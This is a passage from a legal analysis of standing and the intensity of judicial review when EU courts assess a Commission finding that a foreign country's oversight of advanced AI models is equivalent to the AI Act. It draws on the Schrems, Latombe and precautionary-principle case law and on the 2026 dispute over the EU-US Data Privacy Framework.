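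An organisation could ask a court in Vienna to order a developer from X to evaluate its model as Article 55 requires. The developer would answer that the finding exempts it. The organisation would argue that the finding is invalid, and if the court considered that argument well founded, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The two-month deadline for suing the Commission should not bar the argument, since the organisation could not have sued the Commission directly. The organisation's case is weakest on Article 88, because the developer would argue that only the Commission, and not a court in Vienna, may enforce the duties on advanced models. The organisation could reply that Article 110 covers the whole Act. Both readings are plausible, and the legislature could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the recognition clause.

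### Who would sue, and for what

The table shows how the main potential challengers could contest an overly generous finding about X, and whether they would want stricter oversight of X's developers.

| Challenger | Way into court | Wish for stricter oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Member state | Direct action, with no need to show any concern | Varies with its safety policy, its AI industry and its relations with X |
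| European Parliament | Direct action on the same terms | Varies with the majority of the day |
| Competing developer in the EU | Direct action, if the finding concerns it directly | Wants equal burdens, which could mean lighter ones for everyone |
| Downstream firm | A dispute in a national court, or a complaint to the AI Office about a developer | Usually weak, since it benefits from easy access to X's models |
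| Citizen | No dependable route | Often strong |
| Consumer or safety organisation | Possibly an injunction case in a national court | Strong, if that is its purpose |

Member states and the Parliament have automatic access to the Court, as PILA's *Advocate General Kokott clarifies standing in direct applications to the CJEU* (2013) explains. They could contest the sample finding on the day it is published. In 2006, in a case brought by the Parliament, the Court of Justice annulled an adequacy decision that had approved American protection of airline passengers' data. The Court held that the 1995 directive did not cover transfers for public security, so it did not consider the Parliament's arguments about privacy. A challenger with automatic access can therefore win on a legal error alone, without relying on anyone's rights.

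But those who can sue may choose not to. In May 2023 the Parliament resolved that the planned third American adequacy decision would not provide essentially equivalent protection. The Commission adopted the decision two months later, and Latombe sued but the Parliament did not. Governments have even more reason not to sue, because a government that challenges X's oversight publicly criticises a trading partner and may want the Commission's support on something else. If the sample finding were an implementing act, it would also need the approval of member states' representatives, so the government most likely to sue would be one that had been outvoted.

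Competing developers have the money and expertise to sue, and a European company subject to Article 55 would have a motive if a rival from X escaped it. In 2018, in a case brought by a private school in Rome, the Court of Justice held that a tax exemption for church-run institutions directly concerned a competitor. That ruling relied on the EU's state aid rules, which exist partly to protect competitors, and the AI Act's safety duties do not obviously share that purpose. Nicoventures would add little. The European company would be easy to identify because the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but the finding would not take away any right the company already had.

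Even if such a company got a hearing, it might not care much about safety. Lighter duties for everyone would end its disadvantage just as well as annulling the finding would, and might suit it better. It would also hesitate to argue in public that models like its own are dangerous. A developer from a third country without a finding would probably want recognition for its own country, which annulling X's finding would not provide.

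Downstream firms would mostly want the finding to stand. A hospital software company that builds on a model from X wants the model to be available and cheap. It might support stricter testing if it feared liability for the model's mistakes, but it could more easily write a contract that makes the developer pay for them. It can use its right to complain under Article 89 to get documentation from a developer, but it has little reason to use that right against the finding.

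X itself might want to sue if the Commission withdrew the finding. Spatti thinks a foreign country cannot contest a withdrawal, but in 2021 the Court of Justice allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions as a "legal person" under Article 263. X would still have to show the withdrawal concerned it directly, which is harder when the exemption belongs to its companies.

People and organisations that want strict oversight for its own sake therefore have the least dependable access. A review procedure on the Aarhus model would help them most, because it would not depend on the General Court relaxing its test or on a national court accepting a disputed reading of Article 88. The usual objection is that it would bring too many cases, but Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General, thought that environmental organisations reduce the courts' work by combining many people's claims in one case.

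The legislature would still have to decide who qualifies. The association in Parma would have failed the Aarhus criteria because it was founded the day after the decision it contested. A two-year minimum makes sense for an established field like conservation, but it might exclude some of the people who know most about a new danger from AI. The independence requirement would need more attention than it gets in environmental law. Many experts in testing advanced models have worked for the developers, and a company could fund an organisation to contest the recognition of its rivals' home country.

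## Intensity of review: how closely courts examine a finding

A court that agrees to hear a challenge must still decide how closely to check the Commission's work. The EU courts review adequacy decisions strictly, but they normally annul a scientific or technical assessment only for manifest error. Which approach they choose could determine whether they uphold a weak sample finding about country X.

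### Why review of adequacy decisions is strict

In paragraph 78 of Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission has reduced discretion over adequacy, so judicial review "should be strict". The Court reasoned that data protection is important to the fundamental right to private life, and that a transfer to a country without adequate protection could infringe the rights of many people.

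The Court borrowed this reasoning from Digital Rights Ireland, its 2014 judgment on data retention, where it relied on the importance of the right and on the extent and seriousness of the EU's own interference with it. In Schrems I the Court replaced extent and seriousness with the number of people affected, perhaps because it did not intend to rule on what American agencies were doing.

A challenger who wants to rely on the number of people exposed to catastrophic AI risk would first have to establish that the right to life applies, because the Court counted only people whose fundamental rights are "liable to be infringed". If she succeeded, the argument from numbers could apply even more strongly than it does to data transfers, since a disaster could threaten all of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants with something worse than a loss of privacy.

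It is harder to count the people affected when the harm is uncertain. If a company sends ten million customers' records to a country whose agencies may read them all, ten million people suffer an interference, because the Court treats access itself as an interference. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing ten million people, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. A judge could count the ten million people at risk or the 100 expected deaths a year. The word "liable" supports using the larger number, but the Court had no reason to consider such a case.

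The history of risk regulation is a more serious obstacle. EU judges have decided cases for decades about dangers to whole populations, including antibiotic resistance, pesticides and nuclear accidents, and the number of people exposed has not led them to apply strict review. Under the existing case law, that number alone would probably not justify strict review of an equivalence finding. A court would also need to be persuaded that the finding engages a right and that X's shortcomings put that right at risk.

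### Manifest error and the precautionary principle

EU courts review scientific assessments leniently, mainly on the grounds that the legislature has entrusted these assessments to a political institution and that judges lack the expertise to redo them. The courts annul an assessment only if the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion.

The standard is stricter than it sounds. Since Tetra Laval, a 2005 merger case, judges have checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The institution must also examine the facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. A court can annul a decision that fails these checks without deciding which scientists are correct.

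The precautionary principle allows the EU to act against a possible danger before science has established how real or serious it is. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), from the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark and others feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council withdrew the additive's authorisation. According to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case, Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin. It sued with the support of Spanish pig and cattle farmers, among others.

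Pfizer had a good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The company alleged errors in assessing and managing the risk, misuse of the precautionary principle, inadequate reasons and a breach of its legitimate expectations. The court rejected every claim, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The Council could depart from its experts' opinion if its reasons were of at least the same scientific standard as that opinion. It could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support, but it did not have to wait for proof that resistance had passed from animals to people.

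Pfizer would help the Commission if it refused to recognise X or withdrew the sample finding. The Commission would need some evidence of danger. Measurements of what advanced models can do would probably suffice, but a scenario that nobody had tested might not. X's developers would then have to show that the Commission's caution was plainly unreasonable. Someone who thinks the Commission has been too generous has a harder argument to make, because they must show that the precautionary principle requires the Commission to be more cautious than it wants to be.

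### Risk decisions that fell and risk decisions that stood

The principle did this in a case about paraquat, a weedkiller. In 2003 the Commission issued a directive adding it to the list of substances that member states may authorise in pesticides. Sweden sued, and the Court of First Instance (2007) annulled the directive, partly because the Commission had not dealt with published studies that suggested a link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease. The Commission's assessment had reported no signs of damage to the nervous system.

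The court also found that the directive failed to protect health. In a field study in Guatemala, one worker's exposure had reached 118 per cent of the maximum that EU law set for people who use a pesticide. The court held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety can be enough to keep it off the list, even when the science remains unsettled. IEEP's *Court of First Instance Quashes Commission Directive on Paraquat* (2007) called the judgment a severe setback for the Commission and the agrochemical industry.

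Industry has used the same standard to defeat a cautious decision. In 2019 the Commission classified some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment found in most paint, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It acted on the advice of the European Chemicals Agency's experts, who had relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing the dust. Such tumours are poor evidence of the risk from ordinary exposure if the dust simply overloaded the rats' lungs, so the experts calculated how much space it had taken up. They used the density of single particles. But the particles stick together in loose clumps, which are less dense and take up more space, so the calculation could understate the overload.

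Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because the experts had not considered everything relevant to that calculation. France and the Commission appealed, arguing among other things that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in August 2025. The review was formally for manifest error, but the judges went as far as examining the density of dust clumps in a rat's lung, an issue raised by companies with their own toxicologists.

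Austria had less success against the EU's taxonomy, a classification of economic activities that investors may treat as environmentally sustainable. In 2022 the Commission included some nuclear and gas projects, subject to conditions. Austria argued that this breached the precautionary principle, partly because of the danger of severe reactor accidents. In September 2025 the General Court, sitting as a Grand Chamber, dismissed the action. It found that the Commission had taken sufficient account of severe accidents and radioactive waste, and rejected Austria's argument about the effect of droughts on reactors as too speculative.

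In these four cases, Sweden won and Austria lost when they asked for more caution, while the pigment companies won and Pfizer lost when they asked for less. Four well-known judgments cannot establish how often either side wins, but they show that under lenient review a decision can be challenged both as too cautious and as not cautious enough. It also matters that both challengers who wanted more caution were member states, which have automatic access to court.

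Anyone drafting the law behind the sample finding can learn from the contrast between the paraquat and taxonomy cases. In the paraquat case, Sweden could point to a numerical limit and a worker whose exposure had exceeded it. In the taxonomy case, Austria had to argue about what counts as significant harm to the environment, where the Commission had much more room for judgement. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as an inner limit on the institutions' broad discretion, but doubts that judicial review can enforce it adequately. The four cases support her doubt where the legislation is vague, but they also show that a court can enforce a good deal of caution without relying on anyone's fundamental rights when the legislation sets a precise condition.

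### A strict review that the Commission survived

Strict review doesn't always end in annulment. In *Latombe / Kommission* (2025), the challenge to the third adequacy decision for the United States started from the same Charter rights and strict standard as the Schrems cases, but the General Court of the European Union dismissed it.

The Commission argued that the action was inadmissible because Latombe had neither standing nor an interest in the outcome, and because the part of the decision he contested could not be separated from the rest. The General Court did not rule on admissibility. Its case law allows it to dismiss a claim on the merits without doing so, if this serves the sound administration of justice. So it remains unclear whether an ordinary user of online services can challenge an adequacy decision directly.

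Latombe began with five pleas. At the hearing in April 2025 he withdrew one, which concerned the EU's rules on official languages. The others alleged that:

- Europeans had no access to an independent tribunal established by law, contrary to Article 47 of the Charter;
- bulk collection of data by American intelligence agencies violated the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8;
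- the decision did not secure the GDPR's right to avoid purely automated decisions with serious consequences;
- it did not secure the GDPR's standard for keeping data safe.

The plea about the tribunal concerned the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created in 2022 to replace the Privacy Shield ombudsperson. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to her national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. If she disagrees with the officer's decision, she can ask the court to review it.

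Latombe argued that the review court depended on the executive. The Attorney General appoints its judges, after consulting an oversight board within the executive branch, and the officer whose decisions it reviews works for the head of the intelligence services. The General Court considered the officer's independence irrelevant, since the review court can replace the officer's decision with its own. It then examined the safeguards for the judges. They serve renewable four-year terms, must not have worked for the executive in the two years before their appointment, and can lose their posts only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. Three of them hear each case, with a special advocate who makes sure the complainant's interests are represented. Their decisions are final and bind the government and the intelligence agencies. The General Court found that these safeguards corrected the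 faults that the Court of Justice had identified in the ombudsperson.

Another objection was that the review court had been created by a regulation of the Attorney General rather than an act of Congress. The General Court accepted that the Charter's words "established by law" are meant to keep the organisation of courts out of the executive's hands. But it considered the form of the text less important than whether the text guarantees independence, and it noted that the regulation binds the executive while it is in force.

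That last step is the weakest in the judgment, because an executive that can repeal the regulation still controls whether the review court exists. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025), Schrems objects that the President could remove the court "in a Second". The General Court's best answer is that the Commission must monitor American law and suspend or repeal its decision if the safeguards disappear, but this counts the Commission's own monitoring as part of the protection the judges were supposed to review.

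On surveillance, the parties agreed that American agencies may collect data in bulk only outside the United States, which includes data in transit from Europe, and that they need no prior approval from a judge or independent authority to do so. Latombe argued that Schrems II required such approval. The General Court read Schrems II as requiring, at a minimum, judicial review after the event, which the new review court provides. It also relied on a 2022 presidential order, which requires agencies to prefer targeted collection and allows bulk collection only for an approved intelligence priority that targeted collection cannot reasonably meet.

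Latombe also cited Big Brother Watch, a 2021 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights listed independent authorisation among the safeguards for bulk interception. The General Court replied that safeguards become more important as an operation moves from collecting data to examining it, that the case before it concerned only collection, and that prior authorisation was just one safeguard among several. The Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the General Court's judgment sets out this reasoning and also shows a difficulty with it. Under Big Brother Watch, authorisation is due when the agencies define the object and scope of an operation, which is the stage at which the General Court thought safeguards mattered least.

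The court dealt with the remaining pleas more quickly. Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble not this time* (2025) explains that American laws on credit, employment, housing and insurance gave enough protection against automated decisions, and that the security rules had the same effect as the GDPR's, though they were worded differently.

The result has at least three possible explanations. One is that American law had improved since Schrems II. Another is that the General Court may have been less demanding than the Court of Justice; Allioui (2025) takes this view in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. Max Schrems suggests a third, that the challenge was too narrow and the court may not have had enough evidence. Even strict judges depend on the applicant to show them what the Commission got wrong. The judgment gives this explanation some support,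 because the court repeatedly takes a fact about American law from the Commission's decision and notes that Latombe did not dispute it.

### Which facts count

In *Latombe*, the General Court assessed the decision on the facts and law of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it, and therefore ignored later events in the United States. This is the usual rule in actions for annulment, and the Court of First Instance followed it in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). But paragraph 77 of *Schrems I* requires a court examining the validity of an adequacy decision to also consider circumstances that arose after its adoption. Allioui sees the *Latombe* judgment as a departure from that standard.

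The type of case can perhaps reconcile the two rules. Schrems I was a preliminary reference, which can arrive many years after a decision, when the original facts may no longer matter much. A direct action must start within two months, so in principle little should have changed, but Latombe waited two years for his judgment. The General Court relied on paragraph 78 for its standard of review but did not explain why paragraph 77 should not apply to him.

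For the sample finding, the choice of date could decide the case. Suppose the Commission recognises X in January and X's government dismisses most of its model testers in June. A court that followed Latombe would disregard the dismissals in a direct action, while a court that followed paragraph 77 in a preliminary reference would have to consider them. The people most worried about X's models have no dependable way to obtain a preliminary reference, so they might never reach a court that could consider the dismissals.

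Paragraph 76 of Schrems I requires the Commission to check periodically whether an adequacy decision is still justified, and also whenever evidence raises doubt. The recognition clause should contain the same obligation, with a much shorter interval than the GDPR's four years.

### The appeal

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 on four grounds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). He asks the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court.

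Two grounds concern the review court. Latombe argues that the General Court misjudged the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, gave insufficient reasons and distorted the evidence. He also argues that it was wrong to treat the form of the text establishing the review court as unimportant. In another ground, he challenges the ruling on prior authorisation, including the General Court's reading of Schrems II and Big Brother Watch and its refusal to apply the Court of Justice's judgments on data retention. The last ground concerns the President's power to secretly update the permitted aims of bulk collection. Latombe considers the General Court's reasoning on this power contradictory and incompatible with a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on Russian surveillance.

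The allegation of distorted evidence matters because appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to points of law. EU courts generally treat the content of foreign law as a question of fact, so the General Court's account of how American institutions work will stand unless it clearly distorts the evidence. The grounds on Article 47 and on prior authorisation are stronger on this point because they concern what EU law requires. None of the published grounds challenges the decision to ignore events after July 2023.

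The requirements of EU law may be changing. In September 2026 Advocate General Szpunar proposed letting member states require telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, under strict conditions. The companies would have to store the categories of data separately enough that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) notes that he builds on a 2024 judgment, which Latombe also cites in his appeal. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, and it concerns records held by companies, not interception by intelligence agencies. Still, if the Court relaxes its requirements inside the EU, a foreign country will have a lower standard to match.

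### Both standards applied to the sample finding

Suppose someone who can bring a case to court argues that the Commission was wrong to recognise X. The table applies each standard of review to the six criteria that the recognition clause would probably contain.

| Criterion | Under strict review | Under review for manifest error |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | The court compares X's duties with Article 55 and annuls if an important one has no real counterpart | The court annuls if the Commission misdescribed X's law or overlooked a gap |
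| Independent evaluation | The court examines who the evaluators are, who pays them and what access they get, but probably defers on whether their tests work | The court annuls if the Commission ignored solid evidence that the tests miss a danger |
| Incident reporting | The court decides for itself whether longer deadlines or narrower definitions weaken protection | Differences stand if the Commission noticed and explained them |
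| Power to halt a model | The court asks who can order a halt and whether the order takes effect at once | The court accepts a plausible account of how quickly X could act |
| Independent supervisor | The court examines appointment, dismissal and instructions, as in Latombe | The court accepts the Commission's description unless the evidence contradicts it |
| Enforcement record | A thin record counts against the finding, because protection must work in practice | A thin record is acceptable if the Commission acknowledged it and gave reasons |

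The standards differ most over the supervisor. If a minister in X could dismiss its head at any time, but no minister ever had, a strict court would probably annul the finding, since the ombudsperson's lack of protection against dismissal was one reason the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield. A lenient court might accept the Commission's view that ministers' consistent practice of not interfering with the supervisor was enough.

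Strict and lenient judges differ much less over whether X's tests work. Suppose a university team reports that X's standard test fails to reveal that a model can help design a pathogen, and the Commission's experts find the team's method unconvincing. A strict judge is no better able than a lenient one to decide who is right. Both would ask whether the Commission took the study seriously and answered it with reasons of similar scientific quality, which Pfizer and the titanium dioxide case already require.

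A rights basis would therefore make review more intense mainly for the criteria that a judge can check by reading laws and looking at institutions. For the effectiveness of testing, the wording of the statute would probably matter more. If it allowed recognition only where no solid evidence raised reasonable doubts about X's oversight, the university team's study might be enough to overturn the finding, as the Guatemalan study helped to overturn paraquat's approval. But almost any country could then lose recognition over one good paper, and because the field moves so fast, there would usually be such a paper.

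### Evidence that a court could see

Either standard requires evidence, and much of the best evidence about advanced models belongs to the companies that build them. Suppose a developer in X gives an independent evaluator access to its internal data, and the evaluator writes a public assessment of how dangerous the developer's models are. Before publication, the developer redacts most of the evidence the evaluator found most informative, arguing that it could help competitors build equally dangerous models.

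Such secrecy can be reasonable, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk being assessed. But publication might also deprive the developer of a commercial advantage. An outsider cannot tell which consideration mattered more to the developer, or check the evaluator's conclusions against the underlying data.

If the sample finding rested on an assessment like this one, a judge could still establish from the public version who chose the evaluator, what it had access to, who decided on the redactions and whether the evaluator objected to them. She could also check whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer. If the evaluator had publicly criticised the developer's risk report as too optimistic, and the Commission relied on the report but ignored the criticism, the Commission would have failed to consider all the relevant evidence. That is a ground for annulment even under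 the lenient standard.

The General Court can appoint an expert, though it seldom does. It can also order the Commission to produce a confidential document and decide whether the applicant may see it, perhaps only in summary. In exceptional cases, when information affects the security of the EU or its member states, the court can rely on evidence that the applicant never sees. The applicant would then be in a similar position to a European complainant before the American review court, who cannot read the classified file. In the American court, however, a special advocate can read it. The General Court has no special advocate, so nobody on the applicant's side could point out what was missing from a secret test report.

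These procedures cover only what the Commission has. X's supervisor might have read a developer's full results under a promise of confidentiality and given the Commission only its conclusions. If the Commission never asked for the results, or asked and accepted a refusal, a judge could fault it without seeing them, because it would have taken X's word on the matter it was supposed to assess.

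## After the judgment: what striking down a finding has changed

When the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020, companies that relied on it lost their legal basis for sending data to the United States that day, but American surveillance law did not change. Such a judgment removes only the EU act, so any improvement in protection depends on what the Commission, the foreign government and the companies do next.

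### No grace period

A declaration of invalidity normally applies from the day the EU adopted the act. The Court can limit this by keeping some of the act's effects in place for a time, as it did in Borealis, a 2016 case about free emission allowances for industry. It gave the Commission ten months to correct a faulty calculation and let earlier allocations stand.

In paragraph 202 of Schrems II (officially *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered keeping the adequacy decision in effect temporarily and decided against it. The judges reasoned that striking down an adequacy decision could not create a legal vacuum, because Article 49 of the GDPR sets out when companies may export data without such a decision. The Court's summary describes the result as "No temporal limitation" (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020).

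Article 49 is a narrow fallback. The European Data Protection Board explained its limits a week after the judgment, in *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020). A person can consent to a transfer, but the consent must be explicit and specific, and the person must know the risks. A company can send data that it needs to perform a contract with the person, but only occasionally. A travel agent can therefore book a customer's hotel in Chicago, but an employer could hardly use the exception to run its whole payroll from Virginia. The Board also confirmed that transfers under the Privacy Shield were now illegal, with no grace period.

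Verfassungsblog (2020) called the Court's reference to Article 49 "cryptic", because the article's exceptions rank lowest among the GDPR's transfer rules and are not designed to protect anyone. That criticism is fair, because although rules for these transfers still existed, they mostly amounted to a ban for a company that exports data every day.

Standard contractual clauses were more useful. The Court upheld them but required each exporter to check whether the law of the destination country allowed the recipient to honour them, to add safeguards if necessary, and to stop the transfers if no safeguard was enough. *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* (Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of privacy professionals in which 94 per cent of EU respondents relied on these clauses. But a contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency, and the Court had just found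 American surveillance law inadequate. Each exporter therefore had to assess American law for itself, with far fewer resources than the Commission, which had misjudged it.

### Three frameworks since 2000

The Commission has adopted three general adequacy decisions for the United States. The table shows how long each has lasted and what the American side contributed to it.

| Framework | In force | Lifespan | New on the American side | Unchanged |
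|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | 15 years | Companies' public commitments, which the FTC could enforce | Surveillance law |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | 4 years | Stricter commitments and an ombudsperson | Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Over 3 years so far | Executive Order 14086 and the Data Protection Review Court | Section 702, Executive Order 12333 and self-certification by companies |

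After Schrems I, the Commission took nine months to replace Safe Harbour. It had been negotiating with the United States since 2013, and its vice-president, Frans Timmermans, said the judgment confirmed its approach. The replacement's main new safeguard against surveillance was an ombudsperson. PPD-28, the presidential directive that restricted bulk collection, was issued in January 2014, before the judgment, in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures.

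The second replacement took almost three years. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, points out that companies' obligations stayed much the same and that the main change was in what the US government accepted. Executive Order 14086, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2022, requires American agencies to limit their surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also provided for the Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies, unlike the ombudsperson's.

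The Biden administration set up the redress mechanism for EU-US data transfers without going through Congress. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, by Christakis, Propp and Swire, explains why. The ordinary federal courts can hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury, which someone who merely suspects secret surveillance usually cannot show. Congress could have created a special tribunal instead, but opponents would almost certainly have gone to court over whether the Constitution lets Congress protect the tribunal's judges from dismissal by the President.

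Section 702, the statute behind the PRISM programme, still has the wording that the Court criticised in 2020, and in 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must cooperate. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that, after a renewal in March 2026, officials can use it to compel help from American technology providers until March 2027. The related court ruling is still secret, although Congress is considering whether to renew the law.

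The Court of Justice held in Schrems II that the law permitting an interference must itself define the limits of that interference. An executive order sets those limits outside the statute, and a President can change it without Congress. The General Court accepted this arrangement in Latombe, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

### Who bore the cost

After Schrems I, Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, spoke of an "enormous shock" to companies and officials. The data protection authorities eased the shock by holding off on coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016, but they offered no such grace period after Schrems II.

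Meta received the largest penalty. In May 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined its Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, and ordered it to suspend the transfers within five months. The case began with a complaint Maximillian Schrems had made almost ten years earlier. Meta announced an appeal. In July, well before the suspension was due, the European Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, which Meta could use instead of the clauses.

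The company faced a record fine but never had to stop transferring data. The Commission, which had twice misjudged American law, and the agencies whose surveillance caused the problem paid no penalty. Exporters had strong reason to press for a new framework quickly, but much less reason to care whether it would satisfy the Court.

### How the Commission has applied the Court's criteria

Lynskey and colleagues examined whether the Commission now follows the Court when it assesses foreign countries. They collected the adequacy decisions adopted under the 1995 directive and the GDPR, along with the EU data protection authorities' opinions on them, and compared them on a fixed set of points. They left out the British decision on law enforcement data as an outlier. They count 18 decisions in their annex but 15 in their main text, partly because they exclude Safe Harbour from the latter. They disclose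 that one of them, Nolan, had worked on parts of the Schrems II litigation at an Irish law firm.

The comparison shows that the authorities' experts have lost influence. Under the directive, the authorities met as the Article 29 Working Party, which often questioned foreign countries directly. When Israel applied, for example, the working party's subgroup wrote to the Israeli authorities about the reforms it wanted and received an extensive report in reply. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, mostly works from information the Commission supplies, and it enters the process late. Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an agreement in principle on the Data Privacy Framework in March 2022, and the Board gave its opinion eleven months later, after the main choices had been made public. The member states' representatives, who must approve each decision,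 have never blocked one.

The Board has even less say when the Commission reviews old decisions. In January 2024 the Commission confirmed all eleven surviving decisions made under the directive without formally consulting the Board. In 2001 the working party had criticised Canadian law for lacking special protection for sensitive data, such as health records, and for weak limits on sending data on to other countries. Lynskey and colleagues find that Canada has still not properly closed either gap, although the standard has since risen from "adequate" to "essentially equivalent".

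They also give three examples, of varying strength, of the Commission departing from the Court's criteria. One is that the Commission accepts bulk collection by American agencies without prior independent authorisation. The General Court sided with the Commission on this point in Latombe, nine days before the article appeared, so the example now depends on the outcome of the appeal.

Another concerns what counts as a transfer. If a company in America already has to comply with the GDPR because it serves customers in the EU, the Commission thinks that a European firm can send it data without an adequacy decision or contractual clauses. The Board disagrees. This is the clearest of the three because the General Court used the Board's stricter definition in Bindl (2025).

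The last example is British law. Since 2024, the United Kingdom's intelligence agencies have been able to examine large sets of personal data without a judge's approval in urgent cases or when the data falls into certain categories. A 2025 statute also lets companies use data to help catch offenders without weighing the interests of the people concerned. Lynskey and colleagues doubted that the Court would accept such weak oversight. The Commission still renewed its adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom in December 2025.

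*EU adequacy assessments* (2025), a separate study in the *Common Market Law Review*, similarly concludes that the criteria have become stricter but the Commission applies them inconsistently, and that in the past trade considerations led it to approve countries that fell short. The agreement between the two studies adds some support for this conclusion, though they draw on many of the same documents.

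### Only the United States has lost in court

The United States is the only country to have lost an adequacy decision in court. It has lost three, counting the 2004 decision on airline passengers' data, which the Court annulled in 2006 for a reason unrelated to privacy. Canada could not conclude its draft passenger data treaty after Opinion 1/15, but it kept its adequacy decision for commercial organisations. Every other country that has received an adequacy decision still has one, except Hungary, which no longer needed one after joining the EU in 2004.

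The findings about Canada and the United Kingdom make it doubtful that the other countries simply protect data well. A better explanation is that the American decisions were easier to challenge. Schrems could draw on leaked documents about American surveillance and critical reports from the Commission itself, and millions of Europeans used the defendant's service every day. Someone contesting the decision on Argentina or Israel would start with much less, and a victory would affect far fewer people, so an organisation with a limited budget would sensibly choose the United States again.

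The threat of annulment may still influence the Commission's work on other countries. Lynskey and colleagues describe some of the early decisions as cursory and note that their form changed after Schrems I. Before recognising Japan in 2019, the Commission obtained supplementary rules that bind Japanese companies handling European data. But the GDPR's detailed criteria arrived in the same period and would have encouraged the same care, and the Board still had several concerns about Japan when the Commission went ahead. Judicial review seems to have made the Commission explain its decisions more fully for all countries, though only its decisions on the United States have been annulled.

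### The dispute in 2026

The third American framework depends partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors surveillance programmes. The Attorney General must consult the Board before appointing judges to the review court. After a first review in 2024, the Commission concluded that the American authorities had put all the framework's elements in place (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*).

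In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members. This left a single Republican, too few for the board to begin new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Two of the dismissed members sued. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled their removal unlawful in May, but an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order in July. The appeals court then put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court ruling about the FTC, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). The appeals court had still not decided the case in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged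 it to uphold the board's independence.

The Supreme Court issued that ruling, Trump v. Slaughter, on 29 June 2026. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without cause, although a statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the justices upheld her removal by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners like her.

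This matters in Europe because the Commission's adequacy decision cites that protection as evidence of the FTC's independence. The European Data Protection Board's chair drew attention to the passage in a letter on 31 July (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). She asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects how the framework functions.

Schrems had written to the Commission a month earlier. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), he argued that the conflict will outlast the present administration because the EU treaties require an independent supervisor and the American constitution now forbids one. He asked the Commission to repeal its decision in an orderly way, with transition periods, so that companies could avoid the "compliance cliff" of 2015 and 2020. He planned to go to court if it did not,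 as Rath (2026) reported in the German press on 9 July in *Datentransfers in die USA*.

Schrems also thinks the ruling destroys the independence of the Data Protection Review Court. Christakis and colleagues disagree, and their reading is more convincing on this point. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a President, but the review court's judges are protected by a regulation that the executive imposed on itself, and American law holds the executive to such a regulation until it is repealed. The Supreme Court also left open whether Congress may protect officials who decide cases as judges do.

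All three were writing about the legal mechanisms behind the review court before it existed, and they defended its design in 2022, so they have a stake in it. Their argument also doesn't address Nash's main worry, which is that a President can revoke an executive order at will. Trump revoked more than 80 on the first day of his second term. The review court survived the ruling because its independence depends on the executive's own restraint, and its critics never trusted it for that same reason.

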